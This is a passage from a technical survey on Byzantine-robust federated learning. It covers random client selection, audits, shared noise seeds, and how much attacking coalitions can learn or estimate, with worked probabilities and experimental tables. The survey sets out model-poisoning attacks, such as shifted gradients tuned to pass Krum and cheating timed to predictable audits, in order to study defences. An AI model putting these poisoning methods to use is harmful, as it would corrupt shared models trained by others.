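Chen, Zhao and colleagues also surveyed 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities. All 14 offer FedAvg. Only three list a Byzantine-robust rule (Krum, Bulyan or both). These are IBM's platform, Alibaba's, and Flower, which is classed as academic in the survey. Shejwalkar and colleagues had found in 2021 that averaging was the only rule used in deployed applications.

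Lower accuracy and heavier computation explain much of this. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, plain averaging, the trimmed mean and norm-bounding each reached 86.6% accuracy. Bulyan reached 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%. Krum also compares every pair of updates, which takes a lot of computation when the server selects up to 5,000 phones in a round.

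A coalition that knows little can still wreck an average, so a provider that relies on plain averaging is betting that few attackers will get in. These choices therefore aren't evidence that attackers know little.

### How often a draw goes wrong

Random selection limits attackers in a way that is easy to calculate. Chen, Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the server draws 10 of 100 workers. They calculate that an attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least 4 compromised workers into the draw. That is correct if the server can draw the same worker twice. If the ten workers must be different, the attacker needs only 69 (a 99.1% chance, against 98.9% for 68), which hardly affects the argument.

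The 99% matters more, because it describes an attacker who needs four accomplices in practically every round. An attacker who can wait for good draws needs far fewer workers. Similarly, another of the paper's examples puts the chance of keeping up an attack for five rounds in a row at 0.001%, but that is the chance that the server selects one particular worker all five times. For a coalition of 10 workers, the chance that each of the five draws includes at least one of them is about 13%.

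Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, set out the general calculation. If f of n workers are compromised and the server draws k, the probability that exactly i of the k are compromised is

C(f, i) · C(n − f, k − i) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 20 of 100 workers compromised and 10 drawn, adding up the cases from i = 5 to i = 10 gives 2.5%. About 25 rounds in every 1,000 therefore have no honest majority, although honest workers outnumber the others four to one overall. The table gives the expected number of bad rounds in 1,000 for this and two smaller coalitions.

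| Compromised workers out of 100 | 4 or more of the 10 drawn | 5 or more | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 110 | 25 | 4 |

Krum's theorem requires 2f + 2 < n in each round, where f of the n workers are compromised, so with 10 workers in a round it doesn't apply if 4 are compromised. At 5 no rule can have a guarantee, and at 6 the coalition has an outright majority. The risk grows with the number of rounds. If each round is bad with probability P, and draws are independent, the chance of at least one bad round in W rounds is 1 − (1 − P)ᵂ. With 20 compromised workers in total, the coalition has a 98% chance of getting an outright majority at least once in 1,000 rounds.

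Realistic limits on knowledge apply to the defender too, since the server doesn't know which rounds are bad. *SWB-DM* (2026), which proposes a new aggregation rule, sets f for rules such as Krum from the overall proportion of attackers, on the grounds that no real server knows how many attackers are in each draw. If 20% of workers are compromised and 10 are drawn each round, the server would set f = 2, and the true number would be higher in about 32% of rounds.

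All these figures assume that compromised and honest workers are equally likely to take part. Maric and Abbas point out that an attacker can stay away when many honest workers are present and take part when few are. Suppose the 20 compromised workers are always available and the 80 honest ones only a quarter of the time. About 20 honest workers are then available in a typical round, so the coalition makes up about half of the pool. To exploit this, the attacker has to predict attendance but doesn't need to see any honest updates.

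### Why a few bad rounds can be enough

A round without an honest majority breaks the assumption behind a guarantee but, as Maric and Abbas stress, does not necessarily ruin the model. An experiment by Malinovskii shows that such rounds can ruin it. There were 15 honest workers and 5 Byzantine ones, all with access to the same data. In each round the server drew 4 workers and combined their vectors with a robust rule based on the median. The Byzantine workers behaved honestly unless they made up a majority of the draw, which happens in about 3% of rounds. In those rounds, each sent a vector pointing from the current model back to the starting one. This was enough to keep the model at its starting point.

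For this attack, the coalition needs to know only the first model, the current model, how many workers the server draws and how many of those are its own, all of which falls within partial knowledge. Once it has a majority, it no longer has to pass for honest, which was the main reason for wanting to see the honest updates. The realists' claims that attackers are few and that they cannot see honest messages should therefore be judged separately. The first, if true, lowers the risk from bad draws, but the second hardly affects it.

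### Robustness when only some workers take part

The obvious remedy is to draw more workers. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) analyses FedRo, a version of FedAvg that replaces the average with a robust rule, and derives a sample size sufficient for FedRo's guarantee. In the example with 20 compromised workers out of 100, drawing 20 instead of 10 cuts the rate of rounds without an honest majority from 25 in 1,000 to fewer than 1 in 1,000. Drawing 41 guarantees an honest majority. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada object in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) that the samples the theory requires are too large to save much communication.

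Malinovskii accepts that some rounds will have a Byzantine majority and limits the damage. In most rounds, each selected worker sends only the change in its gradient since the previous model. If the loss is smooth with constant L, moving the model from θₜ to θₜ₊₁ changes an honest gradient by at most L·‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖. The server can therefore clip any vector longer than twice that limit without changing an honest one, unless workers also compress their messages. It then adds the combined change to its running estimate of the gradient. With a small probability p, it instead draws a larger group of workers and computes the estimate afresh. As training settles, the model moves less, so the limit shrinks, and so does the harm a Byzantine majority can do in one round. With clipping, the model in the experiment converged to the exact solution.

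The guarantee requires a lower learning rate, at most 1/(L(1 + √A)), where one term of A is proportional to the probability of a bad draw divided by p². Some of the caution that Malinovskii attributes to omniscience is therefore needed because of rounds in which the coalition outvotes the honest workers and would gain little from reading their messages. Otsuka and colleagues add that the method needs large batches or full gradients, which makes it inefficient for deep learning. Malinovskii's tests on neural networks used a simpler variant, which applies the same clipping to an existing robust method.

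Otsuka and colleagues prevent the coalition from ever forming a majority. Their server stores the latest momentum of every worker, which is a running average of its past gradients, and applies the robust rule to all the stored vectors in every round. When the server selects worker i with probability p, the update is

mᵢ ← (1 − αp)·mᵢ + α·gᵢ if the server selects worker i, and mᵢ ← (1 − αp)·mᵢ otherwise,

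where α sets the weight of a new gradient. If 20% of all workers are Byzantine, they supply 20% of the vectors that the rule sees, whatever the draw. The drawback is that much of the information is old. With 10% of workers taking part, a stored vector is nine rounds out of date on average, so the model must move slowly enough for it to remain useful. Otsuka and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR10 with 20% Byzantine workers and 10% participation, the same proportions as in the calculation above. It reached the best accuracy of the methods they compared, in conditions where existing ones failed.

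The server has to keep one vector per worker, each as long as the model. That is feasible for hundreds of workers but hardly for a billion phones. By the estimates of Shejwalkar and colleagues, a system of that size doesn't need to keep them. If 0.1% of the phones are compromised and the server samples 50 each round, the chance that a round lacks an honest majority is less than 1 in 10⁶⁰.

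## The case for relying on randomness hidden from the coalition

A third group of researchers assumes that the coalition knows everything except a few specified secrets. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) assume that Byzantine workers are omniscient except that they don't know the private keys with which honest workers sign their messages or the inner workings of a random number generator that all workers run together. Their guarantee holds as long as the coalition doesn't learn these secrets. A critic can therefore focus on whether an attacker could learn them, whereas judging an assumption of partial knowledge means considering everything an attacker might find out.

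The secret is usually a random draw, as in random client selection, and what matters is whether the coalition acts before or after it.

### Who moves first

Let b be what the coalition sends, r the random draw, and L(b, r) the resulting harm. A coalition that must commit before the draw can cause expected harm of at most max_b E[L(b, r)]. If it sees the draw first, it can choose the best b for each r, and the expected harm can rise to E[max_b L(b, r)]. Hiding the draw lowers the worst-case expected harm by the difference between these two quantities.

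Statisticians make the same distinction for corrupted data. An oblivious adversary fixes its corruption before seeing the honest data, and an adaptive adversary decides after seeing them. Neither sees the random choices that the algorithm makes later. Even an oblivious adversary may know the algorithm and the distribution from which the data come. (In distributed computing, "adaptive" often describes an adversary that chooses whom to corrupt as the run proceeds, which is a different power.)

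Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, express the difference between oblivious and adaptive adversaries through the order of two phrases. A guarantee against an oblivious adversary requires that "for every corruption, the algorithm succeeds on most samples". It is harder to guarantee success against an adaptive adversary, which requires that "on most samples, the algorithm succeeds for every corruption".

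They give an example of an algorithm for which it matters whether the adversary chooses its changes before or after seeing the data. The algorithm counts the heads in a series of fair coin tosses and outputs 1 if the count is a multiple of 100. Suppose there are 10,000 tosses and the adversary may change 1% of them. If it commits to its changes before the tosses, the other 9,900 tosses still make the last two digits of the count almost uniformly random, so the output is 1 about 1% of the time. If it counts the heads first, it can always reach a multiple of 100 by changing at most 50 tosses, so it can make the output 1 every time.

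### A model with no secrets

In distributed computing's full-information model, honest participants have no secrets. Every message is public, and the coalition has unlimited computing power, so encryption doesn't help. Ben-Or and Linial introduced the model in 1985 to study how a group can toss a coin together when, as *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* (2015) puts it, no secret communication is possible between honest players. *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (2019) describes a "rushing" coalition, which waits for all the honest players to broadcast their bits before choosing its own.

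The advantage of rushing depends on how the group combines the bits. Suppose 101 players each broadcast a bit, and the coin comes up 1 if the number of ones is odd. A single player who speaks last can decide the result. But if everyone has to choose before seeing anyone else's bit, one honest player is enough to make the coin perfectly fair, even if the other 100 collude.

If the majority decides instead, and ten of the 101 players always vote 1, the coin comes up 1 about 85% of the time. As in signSGD, those ten gain nothing by seeing the other votes first. Majority voting therefore limits the harm without any secrecy, but it never gives a fair coin against such a coalition. *Byzantine Agreement in Polynomial Time with Near-Optimal Resilience* (2022) credits Ben-Or and Linial with a better protocol, which limits the influence of k bad players to the order of k/n, provided that k is below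 about n^0.63, or 78 players out of 1,000.

Even in the full-information model, the coalition cannot see random bits that nobody has drawn yet, though it sees everything else. When a protocol has several rounds, the coalition must vote in one round before the honest players draw their bits for the next.

### What statisticians have proved about adaptivity

For many algorithms, the adaptive adversary is no more dangerous than the oblivious one. Blanc and colleagues proved this for unmodified statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages of chosen functions. They also wrote that every statistical algorithm then known to resist adversarial noise could be written in this form.

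They also proved a version for all algorithms, but only for an adversary that can add data points and cannot change or delete any. This version requires modifying the algorithm to collect more data than it needs, then run on a random subsample after the adversary has corrupted the data. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the result to every type of corruption. If an algorithm needs n data points against an oblivious adversary, it also works against an adaptive one when run on a random subsample of a larger set. The size of that set is on the order of n⁴, multiplied by factors that depend on the required precision and the number of ways the adversary can alter a point.

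Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a dataset private gives little more robustness than publishing it. In their method, however, the algorithm picks n points at random from a larger set, and this choice, unlike the data, must be hidden from the adversary. With n = 100, the larger set has at least on the order of 100 million points, and an adversary that may corrupt 1% of it controls a million. If the adversary knew which 100 points the algorithm would use, it could replace them all.

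Needing a larger sample is also a drawback, and some increase is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant study the task of estimating how many equally likely values a source can produce. The natural method is to count repeats. Among 5,000 draws from a million values, one expects about 12 repeated pairs, and from half a million values about 25. An adversary that sees the sample and may delete 1% of it, or 50 draws, can remove every repeat, and the two sources then look alike. An oblivious adversary cannot do this because it doesn't know which draws will coincide. With M possible values, the task takes about √M draws against oblivious deletion and about M against adaptive deletion.

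Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found a similar gap in a problem closer to machine learning. The data are vectors with d coordinates and independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each. The task is to decide whether their mean is zero or has a length of at least α, when an adversary controls a share ε of them. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of vectors needed is

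- √d/α² with no adversary
- max(√d/α², dε³/α⁴, min(d^(2/3)·ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dε/α²)) against an oblivious adversary
- max(√d/α², dε²/α⁴) against an adaptive one.

With 100 million coordinates, α = 0.1 and ε = 1%, the formulas give these sizes. The last row is for estimating the mean to within α, which takes d/α² vectors.

| Task | No adversary | Oblivious | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the mean is zero | 1 million | 4.6 million | 100 million |
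| Estimate the mean | 10 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion |

A rough calculation shows where the adaptive term comes from. The natural test adds up all n vectors and measures the length of the sum. The inner product of an honest vector with the sum of the others typically varies by about √(nd). An adversary that has seen the sample can give each of its εn vectors an inner product of about √(nd) with the honest sum, which is not suspicious in any one vector. This raises the squared length of the total by about 2εn√(nd). A real mean of length α raises it by α²n², which is larger than the adversary's effect only when n exceeds about 4ε²d/α⁴. This matches the formula apart from the factor of 4. An oblivious adversary doesn't know which way the honest sum will point, so it can't align its vectors with that sum.

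This gap gives limited support for hiding honest updates in distributed learning. A server that aggregates updates is estimating a mean, and Canonne and colleagues note that adaptivity does not change the sample size needed for estimation. The gap in testing also seems to disappear in practice. Their test against an oblivious adversary includes a step that takes too long to compute, and they give strong evidence that any fast test needs as many vectors against an oblivious adversary as against an adaptive one.

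The theory better supports hiding the algorithm's own random choices until the coalition has committed. Several defences in distributed learning do this, and they differ in what fails if the coalition learns those choices early.

### Random audits

Gorbunov and colleagues designed their system for volunteers who train a model together without a trusted server. All workers have access to the whole training set, and a public seed determines which examples each worker uses in a given round. Anyone can therefore repeat another worker's calculation and check the result. Checking everything would double the work, so the system checks a random sample:

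1. Each worker computes its gradient and broadcasts a hash of it, a short fingerprint that a different gradient will not match.
2. The workers exchange gradients and combine them, with each worker responsible for one part of the vector.
3. The workers jointly generate a random number.
4. The number selects m workers as validators and m others as their targets. Each validator recalculates its target's gradient and compares it with the hash.
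5. If a validator reports a mismatch, everybody repeats the calculation. The workers then ban the cheat, or the validator if the accusation was false.

The workers generate the random number by applying the odd-or-even rule described above to long strings of bits. Each worker picks a random string and broadcasts a hash of it. Once all the hashes have arrived, the workers reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit. Nobody can change a string after seeing the others, so the result is unpredictable if even one worker chose honestly. Each worker broadcasts only three short values, however large the model is.

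Suppose an honest validator has a 5% chance of checking a given worker in each round. A worker that cheats in every round has a 99.4% chance of being caught within 100 rounds (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). On average, it cheats 20 times, including the time it is caught, and cheating less often doesn't change this average. A worker that cheats in only five of the 100 rounds has only a 23% chance of being caught, but it also does less damage. The audits limit the total number of false updates, and the aggregation limits the harm each one does. A worker that can foresee the audits can cheat only in rounds when it won't be checked, so it is never caught.

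The convergence proof follows the same reasoning. When the workers don't know how many of them are attacking, Gorbunov and colleagues bound the expected squared error of the combined gradient in an attacked round by about 42 times the variance of the gradient noise. In a round without an attack, the coalition adds no error. The proof uses the audits to show that the expected number of attacked rounds is finite. If the coalition learns the draws in advance, this step fails, and an error of that size can recur in every round.

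For a non-convex loss, reducing the length of the gradient to a small target η takes a number of rounds that grows like 1/η⁴ even if everyone is honest. If the coalition doesn't learn the secret, it adds only a term that grows like 1/η², which becomes negligible by comparison as η shrinks. In an earlier bound for the same type of aggregation without audits, the coalition's term also grew like 1/η⁴.

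The theorem assumes that at most about 10% of workers are Byzantine, but Gorbunov and colleagues tested a much higher share when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR10 with 16 workers, seven of them Byzantine. With one validator per round, the chance that an honest validator checks a Byzantine worker is (7/16) × (9/15), or 26%, in the first attacked round. Repeating the calculation after each ban gives an average of 37 rounds to remove all seven, if they attack every round. In the experiments, removing them usually took fewer than 150 rounds. With the tighter of two settings for the aggregation rule, the model recovered from every attack except one that keeps false gradients within the normal spread of honest ones. Guaranteeing recovery from that attack required two validators, which used an eighth of the computing power.

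Audits work only when a validator can repeat the calculation, so hospitals that keep their records private cannot check one another this way.

### Random grouping

A server can also use a random draw to make honest updates more alike before it aggregates them. An experiment in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) showed why this might help. Twenty workers with very different data, none of them attackers, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Plain averaging reached 99% accuracy and Krum only 90%, because Krum uses a single worker's update and no single worker was representative.

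In bucketing, the server shuffles the updates, splits them into groups of s, averages each group, and gives the averages to a robust rule. Suppose four honest workers send 1, 1, −1 and −1, which have a variance of 1, and the server forms pairs. One of the three possible pairings puts equal values together and leaves the variance at 1. The other two make both averages 0, so the expected variance is 1/3.

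The drawback is that one Byzantine worker can now corrupt its whole group's average. If two of 20 workers are Byzantine and the groups are pairs, up to two of the ten averages are corrupted, so the Byzantine share can double from 10% to 20%. With four Byzantine workers it can reach 40%, which violates Krum's condition 2f + 2 < n, because f = 4 and n = 10.

Karimireddy and colleagues allow the coalition to know the state of every other worker, but their proof averages over all shuffles, which requires the shuffle to be independent of the honest updates. This step still holds if the coalition learns the shuffle just before it sends its vectors, because the honest updates are already fixed and a rule with an (f, κ) guarantee tolerates anything in the spoiled groups. But if the coalition learns the shuffle a round earlier, it can try to steer the model towards parameters at which workers in the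 same group have similar gradients, as in the pairing that leaves the variance at 1. The honest updates then depend on the shuffle, so the expected reduction in variance no longer applies.

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues object to relying on chance at all. For any given shuffle, grouping doesn't help with some sets of honest updates, so the server may draw a bad shuffle even if it stays secret. Their own method, nearest neighbour mixing, uses no random draw, and its guarantee holds for every list of updates. Random grouping takes less computation, since mixing compares every pair of updates, but a designer who has enough computing power for mixing doesn't need a secret shuffle.

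### Seeds shared between workers

Some defences need a secret that lasts throughout training. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) want to protect the workers' data as well as the model. Their server follows the algorithm but may try to infer private data from the updates it receives, and Byzantine workers may help it. The standard protection is for each worker to add random noise to its update. (In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) show that enough noise can also weaken attacks that depend on detecting individual data points.) But if each worker's noise is independent, protecting the data takes so much of it that the model becomes less accurate.

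In the system of Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, every pair of workers agrees on a secret seed before training starts. In each round, both workers generate the same noise vector from the seed, and one adds it to its update while the other subtracts it. Each worker also adds a little noise of its own. The shared noise hides the individual updates but cancels when honest updates are summed.

A Byzantine worker knows the seeds it shares with honest workers and can pass them to the server. It doesn't know the seeds that honest workers share with one another, which the privacy theorem depends on. Suppose 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine, all 10 pass their seeds to the server, and the designer gives the shared-seed noise and the independent noise equal variance. By the theorem's condition, each then needs only about 1/45 of the variance that independent noise alone would need.

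If every seed leaks, the server can subtract all the shared noise from each update. This leaves only the worker's own noise, which has about 1/45 of the variance needed, so the privacy proof fails. The aggregation rule remains as robust as before, since its bound holds for any list of vectors. A designer who expects the seeds to leak can restore privacy by adding more independent noise, but this makes the model less accurate.

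The experiments suggest how much accuracy depends on keeping the seeds secret. With 5 of 100 workers attacking and no seeds leaked, the model reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits, the same as ordinary training with a fully trusted server and no attackers. When all five attackers passed their seeds to the server, accuracy fell by 8%. The difference was negligible on pictures of clothing. Plain training with independent noise alone reached only about 30%.

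### Leaks and insiders

The weakness of this approach is that secrets can leak. An attacker may copy a file from the server, an employee may sell a random seed, or a member of the coalition may be among those entrusted with the secret. Researchers who assume the coalition has full knowledge do so partly to avoid having to worry about leaks.

A secret drawn after the coalition has committed to its gradients cannot leak in time to help it. In the audit system, the workers generate the random number only after every worker has broadcast a hash of its gradient. If the coalition then steals the number, it learns which of its members are about to be caught, but the hashes prevent it from changing their gradients. An insider wouldn't help much either, because the coalition can't predict the number without the random string of every honest worker.

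The last worker to reveal its string can work out the result before the others do. If the result would expose a member of the coalition, that worker can withhold its string and force a new draw. Gorbunov and colleagues close this loophole by banning any worker that withholds its string, so the coalition loses a member either way.

Other systems divide the secret among machines so that no small group can recover it. *Aleph* (2019), a protocol with which computers agree on the order of transactions, splits each secret into shares and requires more than f of them to recover it. An adversary that controls f machines therefore needs a share from at least one honest machine. It also has only a negligible chance of guessing the secret before an honest machine reaches the round in which the protocol reveals it. This protection assumes that the adversary's computing power is limited, which the full-information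 model does not assume.

A random draw has to stay hidden only until the coalition has made the choice the draw is meant to defeat. *Giskard* (2026), a system for private aggregation among many participants, uses a jointly generated seed to assign participants to small committees that each need an honest majority. It generates the seed once, during setup, and keeps the same committees throughout. This is safe if, as the paper assumes, the adversary corrupts fewer than a quarter of the participants and chooses them before the draw.

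The reply depends on the server drawing the number late in practice, as it does in the proof. Programmers often start a random number generator from a fixed seed so that others can repeat an experiment. A server that did this in deployment would fix all its future draws on the first day, and anyone who obtained the seed could predict every audit or shuffle without controlling the server.

The reply also doesn't cover the seeds that pairs of workers share for privacy. The workers agree on these seeds before training begins, and the seeds must stay secret even after it ends, because a server that has kept the old messages can subtract the shared noise once it learns the seeds.

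## Whether a coalition can estimate what it cannot see

A coalition cannot guess a well-made random seed, but it may be able to estimate honest workers' gradients without reading their messages. Honest workers compute these gradients from a model the coalition also has, often on data much like its own. If the estimate is good enough, hiding the honest gradients from the coalition gives little protection.

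### The argument of "A Little Is Enough"

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) gives the best-known version of this argument. Each corrupted worker can compute an honest gradient on its own data before sending something else. If all workers draw their data from the same distribution, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these gradients in each coordinate approximate those of the honest workers' gradients. The coalition then sends μ + zσ, which shifts the estimated mean by z standard deviations in every coordinate. No single coordinate looks unusual, but all the corrupted workers push in the same direction every round, so the effect accumulates.

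Baruch and colleagues choose z so that the coalition controls the median. With 50 workers, 24 of them corrupted, the coalition is two short of a majority of 26, so it needs the values of two honest workers to fall beyond its own shifted value. Two out of 50 is 4%, and 4% of a normal distribution is more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so z = 1.75.

The figure of 1.75 is a little too high, because only 26 of the 50 workers are honest. Two of those 26 is 7.7%, which gives z = 1.43. One of the paper's published NeurIPS (2019) reviews gives the formula in this form, and *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) uses the same version. In any one coordinate, the chance that at least two honest workers lie beyond the shifted value is 28% at 1.75 and 60% at 1.43. The formula is also of little use when there are few workers. With ten workers, two of them corrupted,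 the corrected version allows no shift at all. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the formula's shift was ineffective in tests simulating a small group of institutions, and it sets the value by hand.

The main experiment used CIFAR10 and 51 workers, a fifth of them corrupted, with a shift of one standard deviation. The original formula gives only about 0.5 standard deviations for a coalition that small, but a shifted value can do damage without becoming the median. Without an attack, the network reached 59.6% accuracy. Relative to that baseline, the attack reduced accuracy by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan and 45% with a variant of the trimmed mean. Plain averaging lost the least, 28%, because it diluted the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation.

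Those results cover only the defences of 2019. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) argues that no rule can stop this attack by looking at a single round, because the coalition's values are statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The paper's method also uses the workers' past behaviour, and it was as accurate as training on honest workers alone.

The claim about single rounds was too strong. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) proposed a rule called divide-and-conquer, or DnC, which keeps no history. It picks a random subset of coordinates, finds the direction in which the workers' vectors vary most, and discards the vectors that lie farthest along it. On CIFAR10, the attack reduced accuracy by 3 percentage points under DnC and 34 under Bulyan, even though the attacker saw the honest gradients. A shift that is invisible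 in one coordinate can be obvious when thousands of coordinates are shifted together. Suppose 10 of 50 workers share a shift of one standard deviation in each coordinate and the honest errors are independent. The vectors then vary about eight times as much along the shared shift as honest noise alone would make them vary in any direction.

So small shifts no longer defeat every defence. The estimation argument doesn't depend on them, though, because a coalition can use the same estimate for a different attack.

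### How accurate the estimate is

The mean of m independent gradients typically misses the true mean by σ/√m in each coordinate, where σ is that coordinate's standard deviation. A coalition with ten gradients can therefore estimate the mean to within about 0.32 standard deviations and the standard deviation to within about 24%. Whether these estimates are accurate enough depends on how the coalition wants to use them.

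A coalition needs little accuracy to get a vector past Krum. Suppose 10 of 50 workers are corrupted and honest errors are independent across a large number d of coordinates. The squared distance between any two honest vectors is then close to 2dσ². Krum scores each vector by summing the squared distances to its 38 nearest neighbours, so an honest vector scores about 76dσ². The ten corrupted workers all send the same vector, shifted by z standard deviations. Each corrupted vector's 38 nearest neighbours are the nine other copies, at distance zero, and 29 honest vectors.

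If the coalition knows the true mean, each of those 29 gradients is at a squared distance of 1 + z² from the false vector, and Krum selects the false vector as long as 29(1 + z²) is below 76, which allows z up to 1.27. If the coalition has to estimate the mean from ten gradients, the error of 0.32σ in each coordinate adds 0.32² = 0.1 to each squared distance, and the limit falls to 1.23. The same calculation gives the following limits for other coalitions.

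| Corrupted workers out of 50 | Typical error of the estimated mean | Largest shift, true mean known | Largest shift, mean estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | none |
| 2 | 0.71σ | 1.02σ | 0.74σ |
| 5 | 0.45σ | 1.10σ | 1.00σ |
| 10 | 0.32σ | 1.27σ | 1.23σ |
| 20 | 0.22σ | 2.29σ | 2.27σ |

Through ignorance, a coalition of ten loses almost none of its room, a pair loses more than a quarter, and a lone worker loses all of it. But the first column is calculated with one gradient per worker. The loss depends on the number of independent gradients, so a corrupted worker with plenty of clean data can reduce it by computing gradients on many different batches. Baruch and colleagues point out that against Krum only one worker has to send the false vector.

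Even a very small coalition has other sources of information. The attack in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) estimates the current honest model from the history of shared models. *PoisonedFL* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) uses neither the updates nor the data of honest workers, relying instead on corrupted updates that stay consistent from round to round.

Estimating which way the honest workers will move the model is harder, because the coalition needs the sign of the mean gradient in each coordinate, and the mean is often small compared with the noise. If the true mean is a tenth of a standard deviation above zero, the average of ten sampled gradients will fall below zero 38% of the time. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, measured how often a coalition holding a fifth of the workers guessed the direction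 correctly. It was right for 72% of the model's parameters with 50 workers and 76% with 100, where coin-tossing would give 50%. A coalition that guessed 76% of the signs correctly would push the other 24% of the parameters the wrong way, so if every parameter counted equally, it would achieve about half the effect of one that knew every sign.

### Experiments with and without the honest messages

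Most of the many tests of "A Little Is Enough" can't settle how well estimation works in practice, because they give the attacker the information it would otherwise have to estimate. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) still uses the attack as a standard test, and computes it from the honest workers' actual mean and spread. In the experiments of *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, the Byzantine workers have the whole training set.

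Papers also label the same attack inconsistently. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) calls the attacker omniscient, while *The Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks in Federated Learning with Compression* (2025) lists the attack as non-omniscient but lets it examine the honest updates. The doubt goes back to the original paper. Its algorithm takes only the corrupted workers' parameters as input, but a NeurIPS reviewer complained that the evaluation did not say whether the 12 attackers were omniscient. The reviewer added that if they were, nothing in the paper would support the claim of a non-omniscient attack.

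Three other studies do compare coalitions with different knowledge. Fang and colleagues simulated 100 workers with moderately different data, 20 of them corrupted. The corrupted workers try to move the model in the opposite direction from the one it would otherwise take. Fang and colleagues compared attackers who knew every worker's data and local model with attackers who had only partial knowledge. They used five combinations of dataset and model and ran each test 50 times.

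Krum did badly whether or not the coalition could see the honest models. Hiding them protected the trimmed mean more, especially in the simplest task, logistic regression on handwritten digits. The error rate there was 12% without an attack, 52% under the fully informed attack and 23% under the partly informed one, so hiding the models removed almost three-quarters of the damage. On images of tissue from cancer patients it removed none, and the error rate was 69% under both attacks. Against the trimmed mean, as in the earlier five-worker example, the coalition has to choose the right side of the honest values but doesn't need to know exactly where they end. Wrong guesses about direction probably explain most of the difference between the two attacks.

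Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested four coalitions, which differed in whether they knew the honest gradients and whether they knew the aggregation rule. Each coalition controlled a fifth of the workers. A coalition that didn't know the honest gradients used gradients computed on its own clean data instead. The table below averages the results of the strongest attack they tested in each condition over five rules (Krum, MultiKrum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the median). "Similar data" covers four combinations of dataset and network in which all workers drew from the same distribution. In FEMNIST, each worker has one person's handwriting.

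The third study concerns local differential privacy, in which each worker adds noise to its update before sending it. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) define three levels of knowledge in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*. With global knowledge, the coalition knows the number of honest workers and intercepts their noisy updates. With partial knowledge, it knows only the number (a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this field), and with local knowledge, it knows neither the number nor the updates. Three of the 20 workers were corrupted in the trimmed-mean tests, and two in the plain-averaging tests.

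Damage in the table is the rise in the error rate, in percentage points.

| Study and setting | What the coalition loses | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, Krum | Honest data and models | 55 | 51 |
| Same study, trimmed mean | Honest data and models | 28 | 20 |
| Same study, median | Honest data and models | 25 | 19 |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, similar data | Honest gradients | 32 | 29 |
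| Same study, similar data | The aggregation rule as well | 29 | 28 |
| Same study, FEMNIST | Honest gradients | 41 | 28 |
| Same study, FEMNIST | The aggregation rule as well | 28 | 33 |
| Wang and colleagues, trimmed mean | Honest updates | over 28 | 13 |
| Same study, trimmed mean | The number of honest workers as well | 13 | 9 |
| Same study, plain averaging | The number of honest workers | 63 | 40 |

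When workers have similar data, an attack does only slightly less damage if the coalition cannot see the honest gradients, and in some results it does more. One attack on MultiKrum did 3.9 points more damage without the honest gradients than with them, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to chance, since they trained afresh for each condition and averaged only three runs.

The large drop in Wang and colleagues' trimmed-mean test is hard to interpret because the coalition with global knowledge also runs a more elaborate attack, trimming its own vector to fit the range the server will accept. The result for plain averaging is easier to explain. To steer an average, the coalition has to cancel the honest updates. It can estimate one honest update from its own data, but it must know how many there are to cancel. Given that number, a coalition of two workers out of 20 reduced most models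 to guessing, so also knowing the honest updates could do almost no further damage.

### Different data, and unrepresentative coalitions

Baruch and colleagues say a coalition needs to control a "representative portion" of the workers. A reviewer asked what that meant, and the answer matters most when workers have different data.

Differences between workers do not by themselves spoil the coalition's estimate of the honest mean. If the corrupted workers are a random sample of all workers, their gradients vary about as much as everyone else's, and ten of them still locate the honest mean to within about 0.32 standard deviations. The standard deviation is larger when workers differ more, but so is the range in which a false vector can pass for an honest one. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that this also makes it hard for the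 defender to tell honest outliers from Byzantine vectors. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that Krum may even treat a well-placed attack as the honest consensus.

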